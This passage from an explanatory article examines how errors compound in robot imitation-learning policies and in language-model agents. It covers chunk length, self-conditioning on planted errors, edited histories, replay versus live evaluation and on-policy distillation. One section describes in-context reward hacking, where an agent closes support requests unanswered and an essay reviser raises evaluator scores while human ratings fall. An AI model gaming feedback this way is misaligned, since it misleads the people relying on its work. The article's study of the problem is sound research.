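Here $\alpha_f$ is the value of seeing the recent states, and $\epsilon_f$ is the largest loss a wrong guess about them can cause. $P_f$ is the probability that the world moves to the expected next state. The terms $\alpha_b$, $\epsilon_b$ and $P_b$ are the equivalents for the older states, which the short-chunk policy must infer backwards.

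In a fully predictable world, $P_f=1$, so the right side is $-\alpha_b$ and the longer chunk performs better whenever the older information has any value. With $P_f=0.8$ and five extra steps, the right side is $0.89\epsilon_f-\alpha_b$. The longer chunk is then certain to perform better only if the benefit of the older information is nearly as large as the harm from the worst wrong guess. Shorter chunks perform better when recent states matter a lot, the world is unpredictable and the demonstrator's earlier choices no longer matter.

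Liu and colleagues checked this with a demonstrator that moves along a line of 11 positions and pauses for several steps at the middle one. Without noise, executing ten actions per observation reproduced the pauses best. Five actions worked best when each move failed with probability 0.2, and a single action worked best when that probability was 0.4.

The same reversal occurred on Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The noise disturbs the robot's actions and lasts several steps at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for one trained policy.

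| Noise level | Executes the whole chunk | Replans every step | Replans every step, picks among samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| 1.0 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 45.3 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 29.5 | 31.7 |

The last column shows Bidirectional Decoding, which is meant to provide both benefits. At every step, the policy samples many plans, and the method favors those close to the previous plan, which keeps the robot from switching between strategies. It also favors plans that resemble other samples from the trained network and differ from those of an undertrained version. The method roughly doubles the computing time. When a real arm had to pick up a cup that someone was pulling along on a string, it succeeded at least twice as often with Bidirectional Decoding as with the other methods, over 20 runs each. But on Push-T without noise, executing the whole chunk still worked better.

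No fixed chunk length suits every situation, and neither frequent nor infrequent replanning was consistently better under LIBERO-Pro2.0's disturbances. Some newer methods therefore vary the length during a run. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) presents a method that learns when to replan from the progress of the task. *PACE* (2026) describes other methods that replan sooner when sampled plans disagree, or that set the length from the network's attention weights.

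Goyal objects that such signals measure how certain the network is about its plan, not how the machine will respond to an error. His own predictor, which used camera images and the arm's position, could partly identify the states in which an error would grow without replanning. It was less reliable at predicting what would happen with replanning, because that also depends on the policy. Neither kind of signal can predict that someone will move a cup halfway through a chunk, so a robot that works around people has to keep checking new images while it carries out its plan.

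## Do language-model agents have the same problem?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task by writing text and calling tools, such as web search or a file editor. Before each step, the model reads its context, which contains the instructions, its earlier text and tool calls, and the results. Its outputs stay in this context and also change the files and databases that later calls read. If an agent enters the wrong delivery date in a spreadsheet, the error is in both the spreadsheet and the context, and correcting one leaves the other wrong. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) applies Ross and colleagues' account of compounding errors to such agents.

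### Trained on correct text, run on its own

A similar loop exists within a single answer, because a language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones it has already generated. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict the next token in text written by people or by a stronger model, but in use the preceding text is the model's own. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) describes this mismatch, known as exposure bias, and connects it to imitation learning.

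*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) considers a student model whose next-token probabilities differ from a teacher model's by at most $\varepsilon$ on the teacher's text. It concludes that the distance between the two models' distributions over texts of $L$ tokens can grow with $L^2$. That is too pessimistic, because the distance is at most $L\varepsilon$, by the same argument that gave $T\varepsilon$ for behavior cloning. The expected number of bad tokens can still grow with $L^2$, as in the earlier example with permanent mistakes. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $L=1{,}000$, at most a tenth of texts contain a mistake, but texts could average nearly 50 bad tokens.

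### Errors planted in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's past errors cause new ones. They gave each model a list of 100 common words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to reply with the running total of the numbers for all the words so far. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

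If every turn succeeded independently with probability $p$, a model would have an even chance of getting through $\ln(0.5)/\ln(p)$ turns without a mistake, or about 69 turns for $p=0.99$ and 693 for $p=0.999$. In the experiment, however, accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. To test whether the longer context or the errors in it caused this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the new number properly, even if its previous total was wrong.

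With error-free histories, larger models did better, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. Errors planted in the history lowered accuracy even in these models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that larger models are better at continuing the pattern in their context, which lowers accuracy when the pattern includes mistakes.

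Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because of their training or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step was not enough to prevent it. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this method suits tasks like this one, where the model only needs to remember the last total.

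Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with agents repeating earlier mistakes. But an agent might repeat a mistake just because it can't do the task.

### Results from 2026

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records without reasoning and write a count that went up by one each time. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count in one of the model's past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, but it returned to the correct count within two steps when a reminder of the true count preceded every message.

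The later answers would all be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, since the model still added one each time. Serval's experiment therefore shows an error that persists, rather than one that makes new errors more likely. In another test, irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, and the count rarely recovered. An external disturbance started an error that then sustained itself, as glare did in the lane-keeping car.

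Reasoning doesn't always protect a model from its earlier answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about shapes. The context already contained wrong answers to the same question, presented as the model's own. Accuracy fell for all three models, by an average of 37 percent, even though Gemini could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. A model has more reason to treat its earlier answer as evidence when the question is the same than in Sinha and colleagues' task, where every turn requires a new calculation.

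Among seven smaller models, those that saw the same wrong answer ten times usually copied it when they answered incorrectly. On four-option multiple-choice science questions, 75 to 99 percent of their wrong choices matched the planted answer, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

The finding that reasoning removes self-conditioning still comes from only one family of models, Qwen3. Newer models also do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on one group of tasks with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short tasks. The score fell much less when the model worked through a coding tool. Later stages may be harder for reasons other than self-conditioning, so these scores don't measure it.

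### When the world still holds the error

In the running-total task, errors exist only in the text. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied errors that also persist outside the text. They took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent filling in a grid, such as a weekly plan, had entered a wrong value. They edited the history but not the grid, then let gpt-5.5 or claude-sonnet-5 continue. The score was the share of the next few empty or wrong squares that ended up correct.

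The score was 50 percent with the original history. Adding a note that identified the error and gave the right value raised it to 66 percent, while a neutral note of the same length made almost no difference. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value lowered the score to 44 percent, even though that value was now visible. Most of this loss came from squares other than the corrected one, and Pakhomov and colleagues can't explain why. The rest may have come from the model skipping the corrected square because its history marked it as finished.

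A second experiment, with simulated everyday apps, varied the history and the world separately. After an agent tried to change a database, the history showed either success or failure, and the database either did or did not contain the change. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Database | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28 | 45 |
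| Change present | 49 | 38 |

Removing errors from the history, which helped with the running total, can therefore make an agent do worse if the effects of those errors remain in its environment. Most of these runs continued another model's history, so models might respond differently to their own errors.

### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

Feedback can also mislead an agent whose history is accurate. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce the number of open support requests and shows it the count after each round. The agent may write better replies, or it may find that closing requests unanswered lowers the count faster. It can learn to do this from the earlier results in its context, without any change to the model's weights. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

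*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) gave an early demonstration of this problem in a language model that repeatedly revised essays using feedback from an automated evaluator. The evaluator's scores rose while human ratings fell. A test with a single revision could easily miss this, so developers should test an agent over as many rounds of feedback as it will get in use.

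Nam and colleagues later found that repetition also makes a model's answers less varied. In 50 attempts at a question from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 49 different answers. When the context already contained one of its answers five times, the average fell to 8. An agent that keeps revising its work may also struggle to try a different approach.

### Recorded steps and live tasks

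Developers often score software agents on recorded steps a person took. For each step, they show the agent the screen the person saw and check whether it chooses the same click or text. In a live evaluation, the agent operates the app or website itself, and the developers check whether it completed the task.

*The Replay Gap* (2026) shows that little of a recorded run may apply to another model. When a different model took over early in a run, its first action differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of cases, compared with 6 to 35 percent when the same model continued. A test on the recording would have scored 92 to 97 percent of the later decisions against situations that never occurred in the live run.

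Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, derive a bound that connects the two kinds of score. Let $M$ be the probability that the agent chooses the recorded action, averaged over recorded screens, and $\eta$ the probability that it chooses a different action that is also correct. If no situation is more than $B$ times as frequent for the agent as in the recordings, its chance of completing a task of at most $T$ steps satisfies

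$$P(\text{success})\ge 1-TB\,(1-M-\eta).$$

With $M=0.90$, $\eta=0.08$, $T=15$ and $B=2$, the agent completes at least 40 percent of tasks. If $\eta$ is 0.05, the recorded score is the same, but the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing. The bound also requires that the agent reach only situations that appear in the recordings, which is similar to the coverage condition in Spencer and colleagues' Goldilocks regime.

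Yang and colleagues trained two agents on recorded steps and tested them both ways. The table shows how many percentage points each agent gained over the model it started from.

| Agent | Phone, recorded steps | Phone, live tasks | Web, recorded steps | Web, live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Libra-4B | 13.0 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| GUI-Libra-8B | 9.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 8.7 |

Recorded and live scores both improved in every case. On phones, the agent with the larger recorded gain also had the larger live gain, but on the web, the agent with the larger recorded gain had the smaller live gain.

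Recorded tests can also understate what an agent can do. If one mismatch with the recording fails the whole task, an agent that matches 90 percent of steps passes only about 35 percent of ten-step tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) cites an agent that succeeded on 12 percent of tasks in recorded tests and 36 percent in live tests. *UItron* (2025) points out that agents in live tests can explore and recover.

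*OpenCUA* (2025) reports a clear positive relation between scores on recorded steps and scores on live tasks. Its recorded test accepts several correct actions at each step. Its live tasks allowed only 15 steps, which left agents little time to recover from mistakes, an ability that recorded steps can't measure.

### Training on the model's own text

On-policy distillation is the language-model counterpart of DAgger. The student model writes an answer, the teacher model gives its probabilities for every next token in that answer, and an update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a common form of the loss as

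$$\sum_{x}\pi_S(x)\,\bigl(\log\pi_S(x)-\log\pi_T(x)\bigr),$$

where $\pi_S(x)$ and $\pi_T(x)$ are the probabilities that student and teacher give to the text $x$. Weighting by $\pi_S(x)$ makes this an average over the student's own texts. A text that the student writes a hundred times as often as the teacher would adds 4.6 each time it occurs. Good answers that only the teacher would write carry little direct penalty, so the student may learn one way of answering and ignore others.

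Because the teacher is a network, it can label every token, including those that follow a half-finished mistake, without human help. Its labels may still be poor when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. Sometimes the teacher is the same model as the student, given extra information such as an expert demonstration. *CV-OPD* (2026) warns that a teacher with direct access to reference solutions can leak the answers.

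*DistillLens* (2026) reports that on-policy methods gave better results than training on fixed teacher text but were usually slower to train. Generating new answers throughout training takes time, as does collecting new rollouts in every round of DAgger.

Nam and colleagues instead trained models with reinforcement learning on prompts that already contained wrong answers. With three wrong answers in the context, Qwen3-4B averaged 65 percent on social-reasoning tests, compared with 47 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning. On logical-reasoning tests, both versions scored about 58 percent. The training did not necessarily help models correct their own repeated attempts, possibly because the planted errors were random, whereas a model's own errors reflect its particular weaknesses.

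### Where the comparison breaks down

Text agents choose tokens from a finite list, so the exponential lower bounds for continuous actions don't apply to them. Foster and colleagues' bound for the logarithmic loss is more relevant, but it assumes a deterministic expert, and human writing isn't deterministic.

Text agents can also reread a file, run a test or undo an edit. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using desktop software and websites. The agents resolved 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Three desktop agents together recovered from 55 percent of their errors, and a web agent based on GPT-5 recovered from 33 percent. The web recordings had no screenshots, so the study may have missed some recoveries.

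Weaker models may recover less often. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from 19 percent of its wrong steps on two tests of tool use. That study counted single steps and used a language model as the judge, so its figure isn't directly comparable with those of Duan and colleagues.

Greater accuracy also doesn't guarantee better self-correction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison in which a model with 66 percent accuracy corrected 27 percent of its own errors without outside feedback, while one with 94 percent accuracy corrected 17 percent. The more accurate model's errors were probably harder to correct, so if both models were given the same errors, it might still correct more of them.

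Whether an agent can recover from a mistake depends on the action. When an agent edits files and keeps the old versions, it can undo an edit in a step or two, so the recovery constant $u$ from Ross and colleagues' bound is small. If it can also send payments, one mistake may be as bad as failing the whole task, and $u$ is large even if payments are rare. A recovery rate averaged over all errors is of little use for assessing such actions.

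Checking the current state of the world helps only if the agent does it before acting, because repeating an action such as a payment can do harm. In Pakhomov and colleagues' second experiment, some tasks involved adding a row to a database. When the row had already been added but the history showed a failure, claude-sonnet-5 added it again in 51 percent of runs, compared with 4 percent when the history correctly showed success. The false entry included a statement that no data had changed, which may have discouraged the model from checking, although it could presumably have queried the database.
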